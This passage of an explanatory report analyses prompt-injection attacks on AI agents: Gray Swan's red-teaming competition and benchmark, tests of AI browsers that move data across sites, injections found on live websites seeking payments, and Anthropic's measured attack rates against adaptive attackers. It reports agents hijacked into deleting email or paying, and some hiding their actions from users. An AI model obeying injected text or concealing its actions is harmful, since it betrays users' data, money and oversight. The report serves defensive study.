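To find out whether more capable models resisted attacks better, the organisers compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 would mean that vulnerability always fell as capability rose. With so few models, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time even if there were no relationship.

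Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, resistance improved with capability. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5 (the smallest model), 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. A company probably trains all the models in a family in similar ways, which would make the effect of capability easier to see, but three models are too few to confirm the pattern.

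Answering science questions is also a different skill from operating a computer. In RedTeamCUA, some agents looked safe only because they lacked the skill to finish an attack. This was probably less common in the competition, because the harmful actions were similar to what the agents were already doing.

### How attacks carried over between models

The organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against every model in the competition and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without extended reasoning.

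The attacks worked 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked against at least one model. The rate against Gemini 3 Pro was 16%, much lower than against its predecessor. Attacks on Kimi K2 worked slightly less often when it used extended reasoning (30%) than when it didn't (35%).

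Attacks that beat strong models usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rarely true. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. Against more vulnerable models, they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time.

The organisers think attacks on strong models exploit basic weaknesses in how all language models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that an attack good enough to beat the hardest target will usually beat easier ones. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks seem to carry over more readily. With only 44 attacks from Opus 4.5, each of those percentages is uncertain by up to about 15 points.

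An attacker can practise on one company's model and then attack another's. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks collected against weaker ones will overestimate its security. Opus 4.5, for example, would have looked invulnerable if the organisers had tested it only with the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL.

Some attacks worked in other scenarios and on other models with hardly any changes. The organisers compared the text of the successful attacks and found 63 nearly identical ones from a single participant. These attacks falsely presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation, and together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers concluded that training models to resist attacks is not enough, and recommended designs that keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions, as CaMeL does.

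An attack that worked once did not always work again, even on the same model. When repeated against the Claude and GPT models, attacks succeeded at least half the time. The organisers tried each attack only once per model during the competition, so some of the results were due to chance. An agent that ignores a hostile page once may therefore obey it on the next visit.

### From competition to benchmark

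Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models, because a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date. The AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

The round in early 2026 produced a benchmark that developers now use to compare models. It has 28 new scenarios in which an attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unwanted payment. Its 1,130 attacks were chosen from participants' entries because they had worked well across several models.

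Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report on tests and risks that accompanied the model in July, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a certain number of attempts. The Decoder also reported the result for Claude Fable 5:

| Model | Developer | Chance of success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
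| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker therefore had a better chance with one attempt at Sol than with 15 attempts at Opus 5.

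The figures for Sol also show that its weaknesses were uneven. If every attempt had the same independent 3.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

$$1-(1-0.031)^{15}\approx 38\%$$

The measured figure was only 20%, probably because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others, so further attempts at the difficult ones added little. A user whose work resembles one of the easy scenarios would face a much higher risk than the average.

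### The September results

By September, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, with material from the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 puts the chance of an attack on that model succeeding within 15 attempts at 1.0%. The best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

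On this larger set, the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%, more than double its July result, and the rate for Fable 5 rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The new attacks were probably harder to resist. The September tests also added classifiers that pass requests about certain dangerous subjects to an older Claude model. A score on this benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without the date and the set of attacks.

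Computer use was Fable 5.1's weakest area. The chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and zero for text-based tools. But these differences are based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. The older Claude Opus 4.8 handled 1,653 of those runs, including one of the five successes, so the 1.0% partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

### How fair the comparison is

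Anthropic published these comparisons in documents about its own products. It had also proposed the original competition and commented on its design. Gray Swan ran the September tests, but it also has an interest in the results because it sells protection against prompt injection.

One difference in the test conditions probably favoured Anthropic's competitors. The Claude models ran without safeguards designed specifically for prompt injection, while Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through the same public services that customers use, which may include such safeguards. Any safeguards there would have blocked some attacks and made those models look more resistant, so they can't explain Claude's lead. But because they may have been present, it's impossible to tell how much of another model's score comes from the model itself.

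The choice of attacks is a bigger concern. Models that took part in a competition tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants designed their attacks for those models. In July, Anthropic warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result was not comparable for this reason, and in September it reported results only for models that had not taken part. But a new model may share weaknesses with an older one from the same company, so leaving out the older model may not remove the bias.

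This bias may also help Claude. In the first competition, only 44 of the 2,679 attacks in the set came from Opus 4.5, and attacks from weaker models seldom worked on it. If the later benchmark has a similar mix, few of its attacks are good enough to threaten a Claude model. Choosing attacks that had worked on several models would reduce this problem but might not eliminate it.

Developers may also have trained their newer models on earlier attacks. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models and on the downloadable ones. It withheld some attacks from developers so that those attacks could still be used as a test. Only the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received the complete set.

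Above all, the attacks are fixed. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security", and it runs separate tests with adaptive attackers.

Claude's lead is probably real despite these problems, because the Qwen Team, a competitor, also found that attacks succeeded far less often against Opus 4.8 than against GPT-5.5 in its RedTeamCUA tests. The size of the lead is much less certain, and both results are for models that their developers have since replaced.

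Gray Swan now publishes results itself in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The tracker includes a second version of the prompt injection benchmark, which the company was still updating in December 2026. Gray Swan keeps the test material private so that developers don't train on it.

Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that the contest offered $300,000 in prizes for new ways to attack leading companies' models. The round in the second half of November attracted 4,508 participants, almost ten times as many as the 2025 competition, and about a quarter of them broke at least one model. Gray Swan lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra as the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the easiest, with 11.4%. But the company uses its competitions to collect jailbreaks as well as prompt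 injections, so these rates don't show which model is best at resisting injection alone.

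## AI browsers that act with a user's logins

The websites in Gray Swan's competition were imitations, and the agents had no access to real accounts. An AI browser is a web browser with an agent built in, usually in a panel beside the page. The agent often works in the same browser its user uses for email, shopping and banking. It doesn't need the user's passwords because the user has already logged in. This is the opposite of what Anthropic advised in October 2024, which was to run the agent on a separate machine and keep sensitive data away from it.

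### The same-origin policy

Browser makers dealt with a related problem 30 years ago. People keep several websites open at once, and any of them may be hostile. Browsers keep users logged in by storing cookies, small pieces of data that identify a user to a site. Without further protection, a hostile page could use the browser to load the user's bank account and read the balance.

The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, prevents this. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port in a web address, so it roughly corresponds to a website. Code from one origin can't read or change another origin's pages or cookies unless the other site allows it. The rule holds even when one page contains another, so an advertisement loaded from another site in a frame can't read the page around it.

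The same-origin policy restricts websites but not their users. An employee can choose to copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another. An AI browser gives its agent some of this freedom, which the agent needs for tasks such as copying a meeting time from an email into a calendar. The agent's history carries over from site to site, so text from a hostile page can end up in the same input as text from a bank, with no barrier between them.

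Suppose the employee has her email open beside the meeting-room booking site. The browser's same-origin policy prevents the booking site from reading her messages, whatever a stranger writes in the room description. But an agent that can read and type on both sites could copy text from one to the other, and the browser would treat this as the user's own action. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) argue in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Even a well-trained model resists injections only most of the time, which makes it less reliable than a rule the browser applies every time.

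### The University of Washington study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven AI browsers in late January and early February 2026: Brave with Leo, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. Claude for Chrome is an extension that users add to Google's browser. The researchers tested Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which lets the agent act on web pages.

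The researchers put test pages on separate domains, with facts such as which animals a fictional Alice liked. They asked the agents about Alice to find out which pages each one had read. They also asked the agents to type into text boxes, and checked whether information from one site appeared in conversations about another. In a simple test of whether an agent would follow instructions on a page, the user told the agent to follow them.

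| Browser | Read frames from other sites | Read tabs from other sites | Typed into pages for the user | Read masked passwords | Typed what the test page instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No | No |
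| Atlas, no Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | No | With permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Brave with Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |

Four of the seven browsers could both read frames from other sites and type into pages, which is enough to move data between sites. The researchers used this to steal test data on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one attack, a page took text from a frame inside it, and in the other, a frame took text from the page around it. The second is more worrying because many pages carry advertisements, while sites with private information often block other sites from loading them in frames. The University of Washington compares it to an advertisement on an email site stealing information from the user's messages.

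The other three affected browsers, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, met the technical conditions for the same theft, but their agents refused the simple test injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't try to write a more persuasive one because they were studying what would happen if an injection worked. Other researchers' adaptive attacks suggest that a better injection would sometimes succeed, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner give no attack success rate for any of the four browsers.

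OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The objection is partly fair, because the user in the simple test had told the agent to obey the page, so an agent that obeyed it was also following its user. Hijacking an agent is harder when its user has asked only for a summary. The design is still at fault, because Atlas carried text across a boundary that the browser enforces against every website.

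#### Forged actions and mixed memories

A hostile page could also try to make the agent act on another site, for example by filling in and submitting a form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner concluded that a working injection could do this in all four affected browsers.

They were most concerned about Claude for Chrome because it could run its own JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, including inside frames from other sites. This lets an agent do almost anything that the page's own code can do. The researchers demonstrated this with direct requests to Claude, such as asking it to change a page's background colour, rather than with an injection.

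Memory can also carry information from one site to another. Atlas, Gemini and Comet sometimes combined facts from different sites in later answers. Near the end of the tests, Comet used past conversations and pages to correctly list seven animals that Alice liked. It could have picked up a false fact in the same way. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give an example that doesn't require an injection, in which a phishing site lists a false phone number for the user's bank. The agent may recognise the site as fake but later remember the number without its source, and give it to the user when she asks how to call the bank.

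#### Safety through limited abilities

The safer browsers mostly gave their agents fewer abilities. When the user clicked a button for a summary, Firefox AI Mode sent the agent the page's main text without frames, and the agent couldn't type into the page. Edge read tabs from other sites without asking permission, but its agent didn't act on pages, so an attacker couldn't have used it to submit stolen text through a form.

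An agent may fail to do something because the software makes it impossible or because the model refuses. The tests couldn't always distinguish the two. Only the first is a dependable protection, because Firefox's agent can't read a frame that the browser never sent it, however the prompt is worded.

Gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the research, and Microsoft's browser was among the safer ones. However, Roesner and Kohlbrenner have published their test pages and prompts, so other researchers can check the results. The table may no longer describe any of these products accurately, because browsers change quickly. Gemini, for example, gained the ability to type into pages in late January, during the study.

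#### How the makers answered

The researchers gave all seven makers more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report, as did Perplexity, according to the university's later account. Anthropic and Firefox had not replied by then.

The paper recommends that people avoid AI browsers for now, and Kohlbrenner told the university that "Browser agents aren't ready for the public". The question-and-answer page that Roesner and Kohlbrenner published in April only advises caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome. Caution seems sufficient for someone who wants a summary of a news article and whose browser has no access to her accounts. Avoiding AI browsers makes more sense for someone who would let an agent act in a browser where she is logged in to her bank account.

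In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits argued in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that browsers should extend the same-origin policy to their agents. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, from June 2026, introduced a benchmark and found that existing AI browsers frequently violate the policy.

Also in June, LayerX, which sells browser security, reported that it had led six AI browsers and extensions, including Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension, to leak a user's login credentials in a demonstration. According to LayerX, OpenAI had fixed the problem, Anthropic's fix had failed, Perplexity had closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma had not responded (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

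### What attackers have put on live websites

In all these demonstrations, researchers attacked their own test accounts. Several groups have searched live websites for injected instructions to find out what attacks other people are attempting.

Khodayari and colleagues carried out the most thorough search, using Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and two search engines that index internet-connected machines. Google searched several monthly versions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Two security companies have reported cases they came across in their own monitoring. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026, and Zscaler published *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* in July.

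| Survey | Text found on live websites | Attacks that worked in tests | Confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages | Up to 8% of trials in which a model summarised a page | None reported |
| Google | No total given | No tests reported | None reported |
| Unit 42 | 12 cases described, no total given | No tests reported | None reported |
| Zscaler | 11 websites | 4 of 26 models made a payment, and 2 of 26 trusted a fake site | None reported |

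#### What the text sought

Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found would do little harm to someone using an AI browser. The largest group, 8,894 injections, were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were instructions not to reuse personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors, for example by getting them to include a telltale word in a form. Another 1,521 promoted a product, a website or a job candidate. Some injections belong to more than one group.

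Only 13 of the 15,387 were attempts to extract information, and nine of those targeted only the model's hidden instructions. Another 157 contained commands, some destructive, such as deleting files. The main targets appeared to be crawlers, which collect web text in bulk, rather than agents working in someone's browser.

Many of the injections would never reach such an agent. More than half were in HTTP headers, which a web server sends with a page but the browser doesn't display. With other hidden text included, about 87% were invisible to a person viewing the page, so an agent working only from screenshots would miss them too. In Unit 42's sample, by contrast, plain visible text was the most common method, at 37.8%. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it examined, so its percentages may describe a small or unusual collection.

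Google's findings resemble those of Khodayari and colleagues. The company found pranks, attempts to improve a site's standing in AI search results, requests for AI systems to stay away, and helpful guidance on how to summarise a page. A few injections tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but these were crude, and most seemed to be pranks or experiments by the sites' authors. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

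The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying numbers, and a rise from 100 pages to 132 would produce the same percentage. If Khodayari and colleagues' rate of about 1 address in 124,000 is roughly right, traps for AI agents are still rare, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with them.

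#### Attempts to get money

Unit 42 reported more alarming cases. One site tried to make agents send $5,000 to a payment account, and others tried to make them donate, subscribe or buy running shoes. A page advertising "military glasses" contained 24 injections, apparently to persuade an automated reviewer to approve a fraudulent advertisement. Unit 42 calls it the first reported injection of this kind on a live site.

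Unit 42 concluded that attackers were "actively" weaponising the technique. Its cases show that some people are attempting these attacks but don't establish that they are succeeding. Unit 42 rated each case by the attacker's goal because it had little information about which methods worked. It also said it knew of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in real use.

Zscaler tested an agent on the sites it had found, which came closer to measuring the danger. In one campaign, a fake software documentation page contained instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence key. Zscaler linked the page to nine other sites through a single account on GitHub, a code-sharing service. One of these sites, a running blog, is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two companies' findings together would count it twice.

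Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, with no spending limit and no real money at risk. It ran the agent with 26 models, and the agent paid with four of them: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of Meta's Llama models. Users might be less exposed than this suggests, because many agents have no access to a payment tool or need approval to use one. But Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*) that attackers may have kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

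The other campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency investments. Hidden text described the fake to AI systems as the official site. None of the 26 models believed this when Zscaler also supplied the real site. When Zscaler left out the real site, GPT-5.4 trusted the fake when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it when it appeared alone. The test measured how the models judged the website, and neither model gave away money or passwords.

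#### Whether anyone has lost money

The licence-key page also gave the address of a cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler checked the wallet's public payment record and found only payments larger than the page requested. It suggested that these might have come from earlier attacks. The payments are therefore not evidence that the page worked.

It doesn't prove that the page failed either, because the site also accepted card payments, which leave no public record. The page was aimed at human programmers as well as AI agents, and even a payment of exactly the right amount would not have shown which of them made it.

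Some accounts have blurred the difference between tests and actual harm. Zscaler wrote that its laboratory results demonstrated "measurable real-world impact". OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, stated that the campaigns had caused financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't identify anyone who lost money, and the agent it describes made its payments in Zscaler's own sandbox, an isolated test environment.

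Khodayari and colleagues tested models only on summarizing pages, so their results can't show whether real agents have obeyed the injected text the researchers found. Small models followed the injected text in 4.2% of trials, and proprietary models did so in 0.6%. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it, for example by switching to German. An agent that warns its user about an injection may therefore still have obeyed it.

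None of the four surveys confirms a victim, but they could not easily have found one, because they examined websites rather than the records of agents that had visited them. Users might also not know there was anything to report if their agents concealed what they had done, as agents sometimes did in Gray Swan's competition.

Searches of the public web also miss much of what an agent reads when it has someone's logins. Common Crawl doesn't include private email, workplace messages or shared documents, and it leaves out most social media. A hostile site could show its injection only to AI agents and give the archive a harmless page. An attacker who wants one person's messages can email the instructions to her, so there is little reason to post them on a public page and wait for her agent to visit.

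## Anthropic's published attack rates, 2025 to 2026

To measure how often a well-made injection works on an agent that encounters it, testers have to attack the agent deliberately and count the successes, because surveys of live websites can't show this rate. Anthropic published no such counts with its October 2024 warning, but has published many since August 2025, first for its browser extension and then in its models' system cards.

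Anthropic's published attack rates fell substantially from 2025 to 2026. They are easy to misread because some are shares of attempts, others are shares of scenarios, and Anthropic changed its tests during this period.

### The browser pilot and Opus 4.5

Anthropic introduced Claude for Chrome in August 2025 as a pilot for 1,000 subscribers. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), the company reported on 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with the pilot's safeguards. In one attack that succeeded without safeguards, a planted email described deleting messages as a security measure, and Claude deleted the user's email without asking. Anthropic also tested four kinds of attack that exist only in browsers, such as instructions in form fields that the user can't see, and the safeguards cut their success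 rate from 35.7% to zero.

In November 2025, Anthropic compared the pilot's safeguards with improved ones, using a harder test. Its attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts at each environment. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
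| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the new safeguards. Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards was no more resistant than Sonnet 4. Even Opus 4.5 would have had an attack rate of 7.6% with the old protections.

The old safeguards halved the attack success rate in the pilot's own tests in August. Against the new attacker, they reduced it by about a fifth for Sonnet 4 and by only a twentieth for Opus 4.5, so a safeguard's measured value evidently depends heavily on the attacker.

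The 1.4% for Opus 4.5 sounds close to safe, but it is a rate per attempt. If it applied equally in every environment, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once in about 76% of them:

$$1-(1-0.014)^{100}\approx 76\%$$

Anthropic's chart gave no rate per environment, so the real share could be far lower.

### Computer use from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gave success rates both for a single attempt and for up to 200 attempts. VentureBeat reported the results for an agent that operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two rates are almost certainly shares of scenarios, because they match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests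 have 14 scenarios.

Three scenarios were not broken in 200 attempts, although 30 would have been enough to break practically all of them if every attempt had carried the same 17.8% risk in every scenario. The agent was therefore weaker in the other 11 than the average suggests, and a persistent attacker could still succeed in most of those 11 despite the safeguards.

In its later cards, Anthropic attacked the agents with Shade, an automated red-teaming tool made by Gray Swan. Shade combines search, which tries many variations and builds on those that come closest to working, with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards for success to make further successes more likely. People also study the results and steer the tool. Shade is tuned on the same scenarios that Anthropic then uses for the test. It makes 200 attempts at each scenario, or 2,800 in all for computer use.

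The table shows the results with thinking switched on. The safeguards are probes, which inspect what the agent is about to read and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction.

| Model | Card | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
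| Claude Mythos 5 | July | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 1.93% | 5 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

Without safeguards, an attacker could break 11 scenarios in February, but by September could break at most 2 against either of Anthropic's two strongest entries, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. That is a large change even for a test with only 14 scenarios. The probes made less difference than the choice of model. Attackers broke one more scenario against Opus 4.8 with probes than without, presumably by chance.

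Opus 5 appears twice because Anthropic retested it, and the two results show how much rates this small can vary. The July figure of 0.54% is about 15 successes and the September figure of 0.18% is 5, in each case within a single scenario. The July card also reported 0.39%, or 11 successes, for a test labeled as Opus 5 without thinking. Gray Swan later discovered that a changed default setting had left thinking on, so this test was actually a repeat of the first.

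The correction matters to anyone who runs the model with thinking off to save time. In September, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 without thinking succeeded in 3.57% of attempts, in 4 of 14 scenarios. The rate in the July card was a ninth of that. Probes lowered the corrected rate only to 3.29%. Thinking doesn't always protect a model, though. Opus 4.8 did slightly better without it in computer use (6.21% versus 7.14%) and much better in the browser.

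### Fifteen successes in one scenario

The July result for Opus 5 is a good illustration of why a rate per attempt needs a rate per scenario beside it. Anthropic made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of them succeeded:

$$14\times 200\times 0.0054\approx 15$$

All 15 of those successes fell in one of the 14 scenarios, where 7.5% of the 200 attempts succeeded. Opus 5 resisted all 200 attempts in each of the other 13. If the successes had fallen at random across the scenarios, any given scenario would have had a $(13/14)^{15}$, or about 33%, chance of escaping all of them, so the attacker would have broken about 9 of the 14.

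The 0.54% average overstates the risk for a user whose work resembles the 13 scenarios. It understates the risk for one whose work resembles the fourteenth, where ten attempts of the same quality would have about a 54% chance of succeeding. Users can't easily find out which applies to them, since Anthropic doesn't describe the fourteenth scenario.

Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know exactly what an agent is doing, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Both points are fair for an attacker with one target. But the September card also mentions that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes, and then each recipient's agent is a new attempt, though no single user sees a repeat. At 7.5%, about 75 of the thousand agents would follow the email's instructions, and at the rate for most other scenarios, perhaps none would. This estimate is rough because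 Shade's 200 attempts aren't 200 copies of one message.

### The browser tests

Anthropic's browser test uses attacks by professional red-teamers. The company selects environments in which the agent is sure to see the attack, keeps those environments out of its training data, and uses a program to check whether the injection worked. The July version had 129 scenarios with 10 attempts at each, and the September version had 110 scenarios. Anthropic ran the models inside Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork normally has probes, but Anthropic turned them off for the test without safeguards.

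With thinking on and no safeguards, the results were:

| Model | July, attempts | July, scenarios | September, attempts | September, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | not listed | not listed |
| Claude Mythos 5 (July), Claude Fable 5 (September) | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 |
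| Claude Fable 5.1 | not listed | not listed | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

Mythos 5 is the clearest exception to the downward trend. Nearly 30% of attempts against it succeeded in the browser, compared with 0.82% in computer use. Anthropic had announced that the model achieved the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark. Sonnet 5, a less capable model, was the most resistant in the browser, but Opus 5 was more resistant than Sonnet 5 in computer use.

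Thinking made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable here, raising the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 17.8% to 31.5% across 60 scenarios. In coding, thinking lowered it from 17.44% to 7.03%. Anthropic doesn't explain either result.

The September test seems to have been easier. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different restrictions on dangerous subjects, yet the rate dropped from 29.7% for Mythos 5 in July to 6.04% for Fable 5 in September. The rates for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also dropped. None of these models had been replaced between the tests, so the 19 missing scenarios, the selection of attacks and changes in how Anthropic ran the test probably account for most of the difference. Comparing Mythos 5's July rate with the 2.64% for Fable 5.1 in September would therefore overstate the new model's improvement.

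#### What zero successes can establish

With auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in either test. The Decoder reported this zero rate, which reflects the model and its safeguards together. Auto mode uses the probes that inspect incoming text and adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. It also stopped every attack on Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, all but one attempt against Opus 4.8 in July, and all but one against Fable 5 in September.

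Zero successes in a test don't imply a true rate of zero. Opus 5 faced 1,290 attempts in July. If each had the same independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the highest rate that would still produce no successes at least 5% of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^{1290}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.23\%$$

The test is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 430 attempts. The attempts weren't independent, though, because the ten in each scenario shared a task and a website. It is more cautious to count scenarios, and zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with up to about 2.3% of such scenarios being breakable within ten attempts.

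Even so, auto mode made a difference. Without it, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 scenarios, where about 43% of attempts worked. With it, none worked, and a drop that large isn't due to chance. But both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

### Why fixed tests mislead

A model can pass a test of fixed attacks because it resists injection in general, or because it has learned to recognise those attacks and similar ones. The score is the same either way, but an attacker who can revise failed attacks will soon discover which explanation is correct.

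In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested this on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defenses variously reworded the model's instructions, retrained the model, filtered its input, or relied on a secret the attacker didn't know. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

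Nasr and colleagues attacked each defense with methods they had adapted to it. The automated methods all repeated the same steps. They proposed candidate attacks, scored how close each came to working, and used the best ones to propose more. One method used the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. Others used reinforcement learning or had a language model rewrite the attacks. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

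The automated attacks reached success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defenses, and the human participants beat all of them. The original evaluations were not dishonest, but they had mostly tested each defense with attacks that predated it.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger on the internet wouldn't have. They could make a great many attempts, and some of their methods required access to the model's internals. Many of the defenses protected text-based systems or smaller models, so the 90% figure can't be applied to a current computer-use agent. The result is strong evidence against trusting a low attack success rate measured on fixed attacks, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

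#### A stronger Shade

Anthropic cites the paper in its system cards as the reason for using adaptive attackers such as Shade. But Shade isn't fully adaptive in every test. For coding agents, Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the new ones, so it is thoroughly trained on the scenarios but not on the model it attacks.

The September card shows how much depends on the attacker's training. Gray Swan had built a stronger Shade for coding, which it trained for longer and on a wider range of attacks. Anthropic ran both versions on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with thinking on, followed by the number of scenarios broken:

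| Model | Earlier Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |

One document reports attack success rates of both 2.68% and 90.93% for Opus 5 on the same scenarios. Its ranking fell from second to last between the two results. Probes reduced its attack success rate by four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

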